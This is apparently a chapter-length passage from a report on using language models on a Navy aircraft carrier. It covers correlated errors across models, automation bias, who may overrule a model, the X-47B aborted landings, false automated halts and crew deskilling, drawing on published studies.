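A ship would more often use models to answer questions than to write programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent at random.

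Models from the same company were more alike. More accurate models were also more alike, even when different companies had made them. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Different brand names are therefore poor evidence of independence, and the two best models may make similar mistakes.

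Random guessing is a low baseline for how often models fail together, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by measuring how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. Their score is 0 when two models fail together no more often than expected, and 1 when they do so as often as possible. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions.

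They also estimated how different the models were by running their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts through a file compressor. Two models whose texts compress well together share patterns of writing. The average shared-error score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so choosing dissimilar models might halve the shared errors but would not eliminate them. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not help; the scores were 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. An officer who finds that two models' answers sound different has therefore learned little about whether the models will fail together. The researchers did not test whether a system built from dissimilar models works better.

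*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers specialized rules, which resemble a ship's manuals more than general knowledge does. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Some of that gap must come from the weaker models' votes. Still, on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

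Models also make similar errors when they estimate probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If the forecasters are equally accurate, averaging three models' forecasts with an error correlation of 0.77 removes about 15 percent of the squared error, while averaging three people's forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 removes about 53 percent. The models tested were not the latest, but Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that better models will not be more independent.

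Using several different models, as Dietterich recommends, is still better than using several copies of one. But a second model should not count as a full second check on a ship unless someone has measured how often the two are both wrong on the same case.

### When an extra guard makes things worse

A check can do harm even if its own errors are independent. Scott Sagan, whose study of nuclear close calls favoured Perrow, turned to this in 2004 in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article on whether nuclear facilities should respond to terrorism with more guards. He gave three reasons why more guards might bring less security:

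- Common-mode error: the added guards may share a weakness with the others, or bring one that defeats the whole system. A guard who secretly works for the attackers is the obvious case, and each new guard slightly raises the chance of having one.
- Social shirking: each guard may watch less carefully because others are watching too.
- Overcompensation: managers who feel safer may take more risks, such as storing more dangerous material at the site.

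A model on a flight deck could have all three effects. It could mislead several stations at once, and listeners could pay less attention because the model is monitoring too. The air boss could also shorten the interval between landings because the settings have an extra check, which would use up the slack people need to correct errors.

The evidence for Sagan's argument is limited. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is at a real site. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, cites interviews with guards as some evidence of harmful side effects at US nuclear plants after the security increases of 2001. He also points out that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards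 needs careful thought, and that more guards may still bring a substantial benefit. For a ship, the same reasoning means watching whether people do the existing checks as well after the model arrives, because an extra check is useful only if they do.

### People checking a model

Most plans for using a model give a person the final decision, but that person is a separate check only if they judge independently of the model. Automation bias undermines this independence by leading people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems because the machine raised no alarm.

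*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
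|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these figures held on a ship, a calculation that treated the two checks as independent would be badly wrong. If a model erred once in 100 cases and a very experienced person failed to correct 55 percent of those errors, an error would get through in about one case in 180. With an inexperienced person, it would be about one in 125. The comparison overstates the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions helped the radiologists and some would have misread these images without any advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study that did include an unaided baseline. Correct advice greatly helped its 223 health professionals, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

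Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The four that did not find the bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and three other studies of such experts found only weak evidence of it. A chief with twenty years on the arresting gear is this kind of expert. But the radiologists were also working in their own field, so expertise is not reliable protection.

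The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If accepting the model's setting takes one keystroke and changing it takes five, a busy sailor will probably accept more wrong settings than if both took one.

Experiments have not found that military subjects simply trust the machine. Defense One (2026) reports that US Army cadets at West Point were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken AI system. They also scored almost twice as high on knowledge of AI, which may explain the difference. The experiment was a survey of 236 cadets with a hypothetical targeting task, so it did not test them when they were tired or under attack.

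*Black Box Warfare* (2026) went further and built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who tended to distrust the system, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations from the system reduced this distrust, which is useful if the advice is right, but in some clinical studies explanations also increased trust in wrong advice.

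Distrust does not make a good check either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, two air-defence systems with similar automation. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, which shot down the British Tornado, and reviewers criticized the training as rote drills. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors worked on identifying each aircraft, and a training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty.

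When USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. Nobody compared the crew's report with the Aegis data in time. A cross-check needs two separate judgments and a way to make any disagreement between them obvious.

### Deciding before the model answers

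Having the person record a decision before the model's answer appears helps keep the two checks independent. The software then compares them. On the arresting gear, the tower operator would call the aircraft type and weight as before, and the model would raise an alarm only if its own identification differed. If the operator was right and the model wrong, the result would be a false alarm rather than a wrong setting. An error would pass unnoticed only if both made the same mistake separately.

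An operator who answers before seeing the model's output has to look at the aircraft, whereas people who have already seen an answer tend to look for reasons to accept it. The procedure also produces a record of how often the operator, the model, and both were wrong, which nobody can reconstruct if the operator always answers second.

Having operators make a judgment before they see the model's answer has limits. When an alarm signals a disagreement, the operator may still switch to the model's answer, so people should check another source, such as the landing signal officer's view of the aircraft. Operators may also grow careless because they expect the model to catch their mistakes. If the operator's schedule came from the same model, the first judgment was not independent. No one can write a whole flying plan by hand just to compare it with the model's, but officers could settle a few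 critical points in advance, such as which aircraft must land first and how much fuel each must have left, and check the plan against those.

### A model as an extra observer

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes the strongest case for using a model as an additional check. Radpour objects to calling a model unsafe for finding fewer than 70 percent of the hazards in a laboratory, since what matters is how many hazards the person and the model both miss. If the person notices 80 percent and the model 70 percent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, and together they catch 94 percent. A tired person who notices only 50 percent would reach 85 percent with the model's help. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent.

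The percentages for the person and the model are examples, and the multiplication assumes that their misses are unrelated. Radpour argues that they mostly are, because a model does not tire, develop tunnel vision or get used to a hazard after months of routine. Radpour concedes that errors become related when people defer to the model. The table tests the argument by varying the correlation between the misses and whether the person stays as attentive as before. It assumes that the crew acts on every correct warning.

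| Correlation between the two sets of misses | Hazards caught if the person still notices 80% | Hazards caught if the person now notices only 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 74% |
| As high as possible | 80% | 70% |

Without the model, the person caught 80 percent. Correlated misses alone can erase the model's benefit but cannot make the pair worse than the person, so Radpour's argument holds as long as the person keeps looking as carefully as before. It fails when the person relaxes and the misses are also moderately correlated. Nobody has measured how much people relax or how correlated the misses are on a flight deck. Some correlation is likely, since models tend to do worse on questions that people find hard, and students and AI agents both had trouble with geometry in the programming experiments.

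The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Radpour regards as mere friction. That is often fair in a laboratory, but on a flight deck a false alarm can force an aircraft that is low on fuel to make another approach. Crews who hear many false alarms also stop responding to alarms.

The argument is therefore most convincing for work that leaves time to investigate a warning. A model could compare each night's maintenance records with the manuals. On *Truman*, this might have exposed the missing washer in time, if the mechanics' records showed which parts they had fitted. A mechanic could rule out a false warning with a short inspection. The model's checks would help only if the ship kept its normal inspections and sailors understood that gear could be faulty even when the model gave no warning.

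### Counting the errors that two checkers share

A ship can measure how often the tower operator and the model are wrong on the same landing if it records both answers. Suppose each makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 landings, roughly one deployment. If their errors are independent, they should both be wrong about 100 × 100 / 10,000 times, or once. If a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, they will both be wrong about 11 times. Five or more shared errors would be strong evidence of a common cause, and those cases might reveal the cause, such as two aircraft types that look alike at dusk.

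The method stops working when errors are rare. If two checkers each err once in 1,000 landings, we would expect only one shared error by chance in a million landings. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA's Butler and Finelli, shows that separately written programs have the same problem, because no feasible test can establish their independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. For its rarest and worst errors, a ship would have to rely on a separation that it can inspect, as it could with the four engine rooms. At least one person in each chain of checks would need to observe the aircraft or equipment directly, not through a model.

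## Who may overrule the model or stop the work

A sailor who watches the aircraft directly and sees that a model is wrong can prevent an accident only by acting on that observation. On the carriers of the 1980s, crew members could often act on what they saw without asking permission.

### How authority moves on a flight deck

Rochlin and colleagues found that a carrier was often run by the book, as they had expected, with formal orders passing down a steep hierarchy. Flight operations worked differently because events on deck can happen too quickly for anyone to consult a superior. Even the lowest-ranked sailor could therefore halt flying, and sometimes had to, without fear of punishment for a mistake. Superiors might still review or criticize the decision, and they often publicly congratulated a sailor who had been right. Flight Safety Australia quotes the captain of *Carl Vinson* as saying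 that "every person can save the boat."

This authority let people stop the work but not decide what to do next. A sailor who sees fluid under a jet can halt the launch without knowing whether the leak is dangerous, and a mechanic who can judge the leak then decides whether the jet may fly. The LSO can break off a landing (a wave-off) even when the pilot has a higher rank. Units also planned informally, arguing out the next day's flying among themselves.

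Rank still mattered, and the researchers thought these informal arrangements worked partly because everyone's place in the hierarchy was settled, which left less reason for rivalry. A staff officer described the various ways the crew organized itself as "overlays" on the formal structure, and many officers changed roles several times in a day of flying. The bridge kept more formal rules, though Roberts thought a similar right to stop the work would help there too. Sailors may therefore be less ready to object to a model on the bridge than to one on the flight deck.

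### Heedful interrelating

A sailor can notice that something is out of place only by knowing roughly what everyone else should be doing. *Collective Mind in Organizations* (Weick and Roberts, 1993) uses flight decks to explain how a group achieves this through "heedful interrelating", which has three parts. People contribute by doing their own jobs, represent by keeping in mind how their work fits with other people's, and subordinate by shaping their actions to suit the joint task.

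"Heedful" means doing all this attentively rather than mechanically. Stephens and Lyddy (2016), in *Operationalizing Heedful Interrelating*, retell one of the original examples. A pilot coming in to land hears from the tower, the LSO's platform and the people tracking the aircraft's approach. These sources are fairly independent, but the pilot can treat them as a single voice.

Weick and Roberts predicted in *Collective Mind in Organizations* that people would make fewer errors as they took more care to fit their actions to one another's. They developed the idea from observation and did not test it. Stephens and Lyddy tested a version of it on 50 teams of three students composing a song together. Teams whose members responded to one another more closely performed better. Those whose members also divided their attention between their own work and the others' felt more strongly that they were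 acting as a unit. Writing a song is very different from landing jets, so the result supports the idea only in general terms.

A model can contribute, since a landing order or a page reference is a piece of the work, but it can subordinate its output only to the needs its input contains. A program planning the landing order can allow for a tanker aircraft if someone enters the tanker's position, but people on a deck communicate much of what they need through gesture, tone of voice and where they stand.

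Representation is harder to judge. A language model can describe convincingly how a flight deck works even if its answers don't reflect the deck's current state. Testers could check by moving an aircraft without telling the model and seeing whether its next plan changes. A model that receives camera images might pass, while one that works from typed schedules would fail.

The crew also has to understand the model's role well enough to picture what it is doing. Weick writes that in a well-functioning group each person can mentally play every role and take over one that someone else has left. Sailors can do this for the tower operator because many of them know the job, but nobody can do it for a general-purpose model. A sailor who hears an odd recommendation therefore cannot tell whether it is based on something the crew missed or is a mistake.

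### Candidates for the expert on the model

Deference to expertise requires an expert, and a ship may have none on the model. Someone could still fill part of the role.

The vendor's engineer knows how the developer trained the model and which faults other customers have reported. That knowledge helps before the model comes aboard and after an update, when someone must judge whether to withdraw it. But the engineer cannot predict individual errors in an opaque model, rarely knows flight-deck work, and may be unreachable when the ship has cut its radio links. The vendor also has a commercial reason to defend its product.

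A sailor who has used the model for months knows its tendencies, such as confusing two similar part numbers, much as a chief knows a machine. But the sailor learns mainly from errors that are discovered. If the sailor asks 30 questions a day for six months and the model gets one in 1,000 wrong, the sailor will meet about five errors and may notice two or three, which are very few to learn a pattern from. An update can also make this knowledge obsolete overnight. Other sailors should hear about these tendencies, but the experienced user's confidence that an answer is right should carry little weight.

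The Navy could train more such people. In *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, Posey, a US naval officer, argues that sailors on watch must arrive already "AI-literate" and that software should augment their judgment, not replace it. The paper is about the headquarters that direct fleets, but the advice applies equally to a carrier. General literacy would teach sailors that models invent facts, but they still wouldn't know which facts a particular model will invent.

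The model is a poor guide to who is right, because its answers shift with the apparent status of its sources. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) attached endorsements from people of different claimed expertise to right and wrong answers. On medical questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 54 percent of the time without any endorsement. Endorsing a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points when the source was the least expert, and by 36 points, to about 19 percent, when the source was the most expert. The models tested also became more confident in errors that high-status sources endorsed.

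The model cannot check whether the person typing knows the arresting gear, so it can only go by the expertise they claim. If an officer writes "the captain thinks the fault is in the pump", the model may repeat the captain's guess and appear to support it independently. Sailors can partly avoid this by leaving names, ranks and suspected answers out of their questions.

A model can still hand over a decision by declining to answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) considers whether people who see themselves as experts may also be more willing to accept advice from a model that sometimes abstains. It measures how expert people feel, which a ship's crew should not confuse with how much they know.

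### Whether task experts catch the errors

The chief who knows the task is the strongest candidate to overrule the model, because a person can reject a wrong answer without knowing why the model gave it. Earlier evidence on mammograms supported this. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than beginners did, but experts also reject correct advice.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants judged some cases alone and others with advice from GPT-4. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right 80 percent of the time. The table averages the results across the four ways they displayed it.

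| | Trained tutors | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without advice, on cases where the AI's advice was wrong | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong with the AI's wrong advice | 70% | 80% |
| Right overall without advice | 70% | 71% |
| Right overall with advice | 72% | 76% |

Wrong advice misled the tutors less than the public, but the tutors ignored so much correct advice that they did worse overall. Both groups would have scored 80 percent by always accepting the AI's answer. The experiment is a weak test of expertise, though, because the tutors, who were 22 on average, did no better than the public when neither group had advice. A chief with twenty years on the arresting gear should have a much larger lead over a new sailor.

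The doctors in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* differed more in experience. They diagnosed ear images on their own before seeing the AI's suggestion. The table covers the cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed. The junior residents' last two figures are calculated from the totals.

| Doctors | Disagreements with the AI | Accepted its advice | Rejected its advice | Right when they rejected it |
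|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 26 cases | 42% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 30 cases | 47% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 48 cases | 17% |

The senior residents and professors were much better than the juniors at choosing when to reject the advice, but even they were wrong more often than right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for a disease of the gullet disregarded correct suggestions and got the diagnosis wrong in 16 percent of cases. In that study, though, experts were more likely than others to abandon a correct first decision even when the AI agreed with it.

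Part of the problem is arithmetical. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice that was right 75 percent of the time, people overrode 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice. They could tell the two apart only slightly, and more detailed displays did not help them. If *e* is the model's error rate, *a* the share of wrong advice that people override and *b* the share of correct advice that they override, the fraction of overrides that are justified is

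*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

With the experiment's figures, about 32 percent of overrides are justified. If the model erred only once in 100 cases and people overrode it at the same rates, about 1.4 percent would be. People would probably override a better model less often, but the more accurate the model is, the more often a sailor who contradicts it will be wrong, unless the sailor has some other source of information.

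Crew members can check the model independently by looking at the equipment. A chief who says "that pressure sounds high" from memory can walk to the gauge and may find a fact that the model does not have. To settle a disagreement with the model, the ship therefore needs someone who can find the answer another way and enough time to do so, but not always an expert on the model.

Deferring to the chief also becomes harder if the software keeps correcting the chief. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), people rated human experts who made errors lower on all eight measures, while their trust in the AI assistant that corrected the errors was comparatively unaffected. A chief whom the model has often corrected in front of the crew may lose the authority to overrule it when it is wrong. The tower could reduce this effect by sending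 the model's corrections to the chief first, except when an aircraft is in danger.

### Whether juniors speak up

On the 1980s flight deck, the sailor who objected was often the most junior person present. A junior sailor who objects to a model's advice has to contradict a fluent answer, and perhaps also the officer who has accepted it. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 clinicians worried about AI that is confidently wrong. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's error usually shows, for instance in an uncertain voice, but that a junior may not feel able to question a confident AI. Some trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of general practice in Germany, also thought that less experienced doctors were more likely to rely on AI too much, and that having few colleagues nearby to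 consult increased the risk.

These are opinions, and neither study measured whether anyone spoke up. The ear study measured what doctors decided for themselves, which is easier than objecting in front of others. The evidence makes it plausible that people stay silent, but it doesn't show how often they do. Investigators found that the *Gettysburg* crew had not given forceful backup, which shows that sailors can fail to object even when only people are involved.

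The 1987 rule against punishment becomes more important with a model. Software can record every override, so an officer could count how often each sailor wrongly contradicted the model. By the calculation above, most sailors who contradict a good model will be wrong. If those records affect their evaluations, they will learn to keep quiet, and the crew will lose the rare objection that is right. The crew can still study the overrides, as long as nobody uses them to grade individuals.

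A model can also make it harder to recognize who has expertise. *Bridging the experience gap* scored the comprehensiveness of anaesthetists' answers. Seniors averaged 91, juniors with a language model 84, and juniors alone 54. The difference between the seniors and the assisted juniors was not statistically significant, but the results were consistent with a lead of up to 17 points for the seniors. A listener who hears an expert-sounding answer from a young sailor cannot tell whether it comes from training or from the model. Crews could have speakers state their source, for example "I can see the pin" or "the model says the pin is in place".

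### The X-47B trials of July 2013

The Navy has one clear example of an aircraft that properly called off its own landing. On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental jet drone that Northrop Grumman built for the Navy, became the first drone to make an arrested landing on a carrier, USS *George H.W. Bush*. It landed again within about an hour. On its third approach, it was four miles from the ship when one of its three navigation computers failed, and it abandoned the landing.

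Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013) reports that the three computers constantly checked one another's condition. When two of them detected that the third had failed, the aircraft pulled up and waited for instructions from a human operator. Its hook and landing gear were already down (The Aviationist, 2013). The test team then gave up the third landing and sent the aircraft to a NASA airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia, which was closer than its home base.

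The work was divided much as it is when a sailor halts a launch. The software stopped the landing, and people who knew the wider situation chose what to do next. The test team also had a way out, because the stop took the aircraft away from the ship and an airfield was within reach. Weick and Roberts found that carrier crews who avoid accidents always make sure they have a way out before they get into anything.

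The program could stop in this way because engineers had decided beforehand what counted as a fault. Cahn reports in *Navy drone fails in third aircraft carrier landing attempt* that the rear admiral in charge said the aircraft had responded as programmed. A navigation computer's job is narrow enough that engineers can say what a working one does. They could therefore write a test for failure, a rule for what two working computers should do about a failed third, and a standard response.

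NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* reports that the drone made sixteen approaches to the deck over eight months, five of which were planned tests of breaking off the approach. USNI News (2013) reported that by that November the tower could also wave off the drone by digital message, as the LSO and the deck crew already could. The software had always included this option, but earlier tests had not used it.

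Nobody can write the equivalent test for a language model that gives a wrong torque value. The computer is working normally, and software could detect the error only if it already had the correct value. Having three copies of the model vote would not solve this, because they may all give the same wrong value. Engineers can define some symptoms in advance, such as an answer that cites a page missing from the manual, or a landing weight outside the range for any aircraft aboard. An ordinary program can reject answers with those symptoms, but it will catch only the kinds of error that someone listed.

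### Letting the software halt operations

A model could also watch the crew and halt the work itself, as Dietterich proposes. He wants AI to detect conditions such as complacency, hubris and bullheadedness. Nobody has defined these as precisely as the failure of a navigation computer, so the software would have to infer them from behaviour and would sometimes be wrong.

The downside depends on how often the software is wrong. The table uses the 1987 landing counts and the estimate of one serious setting error in about 250,000 landings, and assumes that the software would stop every such error.

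| False halts | On days of heavy flying | In one deployment | For each serious setting error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 landings | About 2 a day | 80 to 100 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 landings | 1 every 4 to 7 days | 8 to 10 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 landings | 1 every 40 to 67 days | About 1 | 25 |

The last column is somewhat unfair to the software, which would presumably monitor other hazards too and so prevent more accidents. But each added hazard could also trigger false halts, and after a few dozen of those, the crew might look for a way to switch the system off.

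A false halt does little harm before a launch, because the aircraft can wait on the deck, but during landings it can affect every aircraft in the air. The X-47B program shows how easily an automated system can use up landing attempts. *Navy Wraps Drone Test After 2 Landings, 2 Aborts* (Ewing, 2013) reports that the drones completed only two of their four attempts and landed safely ashore after the other two. Diverting to land was acceptable for a test off Virginia, but a ship in mid-ocean has no airfield nearby.

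Sailors also stop flight operations when nothing is wrong, and the Navy tolerated this. But the air boss can ask a sailor why, usually get a useful answer within seconds, and resume flying. A model's explanation may not describe what triggered the halt, so the crew would have to search the whole deck for a problem that may not exist, or resume flying without knowing whether it does.

A sensible limit is to let software halt work automatically only when engineers have defined the fault, a false halt does little harm, and a person can quickly reverse it. Blocking a launch because the catapult setting does not match the aircraft type meets all three conditions, and an ordinary program can do it. For anything less definite, such as signs that the tower team is tired, the model should alert someone who already has the authority to stop the work.

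The same reasoning supports giving every sailor the right to stop using the model without having to prove that it is wrong. Stopping often causes little disruption because people take over the job while someone checks, but this is true only where the crew can still do the job without the model.

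## Training the crew and keeping its manual skill

A crew can switch off a model it doubts only if enough people aboard still know how to do the model's task. Carrier crews in the 1980s kept such knowledge despite rapid turnover by constantly practising and teaching.

### A ship that works as a school

Rochlin and colleagues described the ship as "one gigantic school", in which all but the most junior people were both teaching and learning. A typical lieutenant commander was mastering one job while training juniors and studying for the next job. One junior officer said, "As soon as you learn 90% of your job, it's time to move on." Newly arrived officers rarely had more than a few weeks to absorb what their predecessors knew.

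Schools ashore taught only the basics. The crew learned the rest from the chiefs, practice, and the "sea stories" that people carried from ship to ship. Most officers became proficient, meaning they could recognize a situation and act without working through the steps. The researchers thought expertise took many years of work on a narrow range of tasks, and found it mainly in pilots and chiefs.

The crew also had manuals, such as NATOPS, the Navy's standard procedures for operating its aircraft. The researchers called these manuals "the book of historical errors" because they mostly forbade actions that had already ended badly. A senior chief said of the written guidance, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it."

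Such a book is useful only if old errors can happen again. Errors with the arresting gear can, because a setting that tore out a hook in one decade would do the same in the next. Sailors in different crews also get tired and confused in much the same ways.

A language model fits this assumption poorly because its mistakes can depend on how someone words the question. The crew therefore learns little from a note that the model once gave the wrong torque for a certain bolt. A rule about which kinds of question the model gets wrong would be more useful, if the crew can learn one and the next update doesn't make it false.

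### Learning where a model goes wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn such rules. Online workers played inspectors on a simulated production line, where a program advised them whether each object was defective. They could accept the advice or inspect the object themselves, and they found out afterwards whether they had chosen well. The researchers controlled the program's error boundary, the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong.

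People worked better with the program when a few features were enough to describe where it failed, for instance if it failed on all small red objects. They did worse when the pattern of failures was complicated, or when the program failed on only some of the objects that fit the pattern. A language model's errors are more like those in the harder cases, so sailors will probably learn them slowly.

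In a companion paper from the same year, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and got nothing for doing the inspection themselves. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the group updated the program, raising its accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Some workers got an update that introduced no new kinds of error. Others got one that failed on objects the old version had handled well, and their earnings suffered even though the program was more accurate.

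The table uses these payments to calculate how large the effect could be. The last row is the worst case, in which all the updated program's errors fall on objects the worker has learned to trust.

| Program | What the worker does | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | Accepts all advice | $0.00 |
| 80% accurate | Accepts advice only where the program is right | $3.20 |
| 85% accurate, no new errors | Keeps the same habits | $3.20 |
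| 85% accurate, all errors on trusted objects | Keeps the same habits | $0.20 |

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A ship's crew could calculate this from its trial questions. Suppose the old model answered 2,850 of 3,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 2,900 correctly, but gets 60 of those 2,850 wrong. The new model is more accurate, and its compatibility is about 98 percent. The crew most needs to study the 60 new errors, because people had reason to trust the model on those questions.

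The inspectors' task was easier than a sailor's would be because it had few features and gave immediate feedback. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations about a language model's answer to one question after seeing it answer another. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to trust them with, because people expected the models' abilities to extend in ways they didn't. This fits the uneven results that Zhou and colleagues found. The participants did not have months of experience with a model, though, so they may have predicted its errors less well than an experienced user would.

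Updates have also changed where language models make errors. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the steps when told to. Those versions are long out of date, but a sailor who had learned to trust the March version on this task would have been wrong to trust the June version.

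General training in AI has not been enough to protect people from a model's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for those whose advice was sound. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it. It does suggest that a ship should test its crew on the model's actual mistakes and not treat a completed course as proof of skill.

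### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Army's Patriot crews had practised a great deal before the invasion of Iraq, but it did not prepare them to supervise the machine. Patriot batteries shot down the British Tornado and, on 2 April 2003, a US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, killing the F/A-18's pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar, believing that an enemy radar was targeting the jet.

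The Army then asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, to study how crews used the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that crews had learned drills by rote. They could respond quickly to an expected attack but had little practice in judging whether the system had assessed the situation correctly. The automation handled the routine work and left people with the unusual cases, which demand more knowledge of air defence, yet the Army had tended to treat automation as a reason to need less expertise. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if a person has to approve each shot.

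Drilling can work well. Carrier crews also drill, and rote practice suits the arresting gear, where each type of aircraft has a known correct setting and the operator gets hundreds of chances a day to apply it. A Patriot crew faced few real engagements and could not look up the right answer. Rochlin noticed the same weakness in nuclear plant operators in 1989. They had rarely dealt with a serious event, so they had little reason to trust their own actions unless they were following procedure.

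Hawley's explanation is an expert's judgment, and better training might not have saved either aircraft, because the identification radio was also unreliable. The Patriot case most strongly supports teaching sailors more than the steps for using a model, such as how to open it, enter a question and approve the answer. They also need practice with cases where they should reject the answer.

### Skill that fades and skill that never forms

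A model that works well makes it harder for the crew to keep its manual skill. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) quotes the psychologist James Reason as saying that people must practise manual control continuously to stay good at it, and that they get little practice when the automation rarely fails.

The best-known measurement of this effect with AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years in medicine, and each had done more than 2,000 examinations. After the software arrived, it was switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in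 the three months before its arrival with those done without AI in the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a lower detection rate means that doctors probably missed some. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

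The software may not have caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres then took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the heavier workload might explain the result. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could partly be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

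The study is still a warning for a ship that plans to preserve skill by occasionally switching its model off. After the software arrived, these doctors did 47 percent of their examinations without it, and their unaided results still got worse. If the software was the cause, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent the decline. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI makes people less motivated and less focused, so the doctors may have kept their ability but looked less carefully. A ship that runs drills with the model off should therefore measure how well people do and tell them the result.

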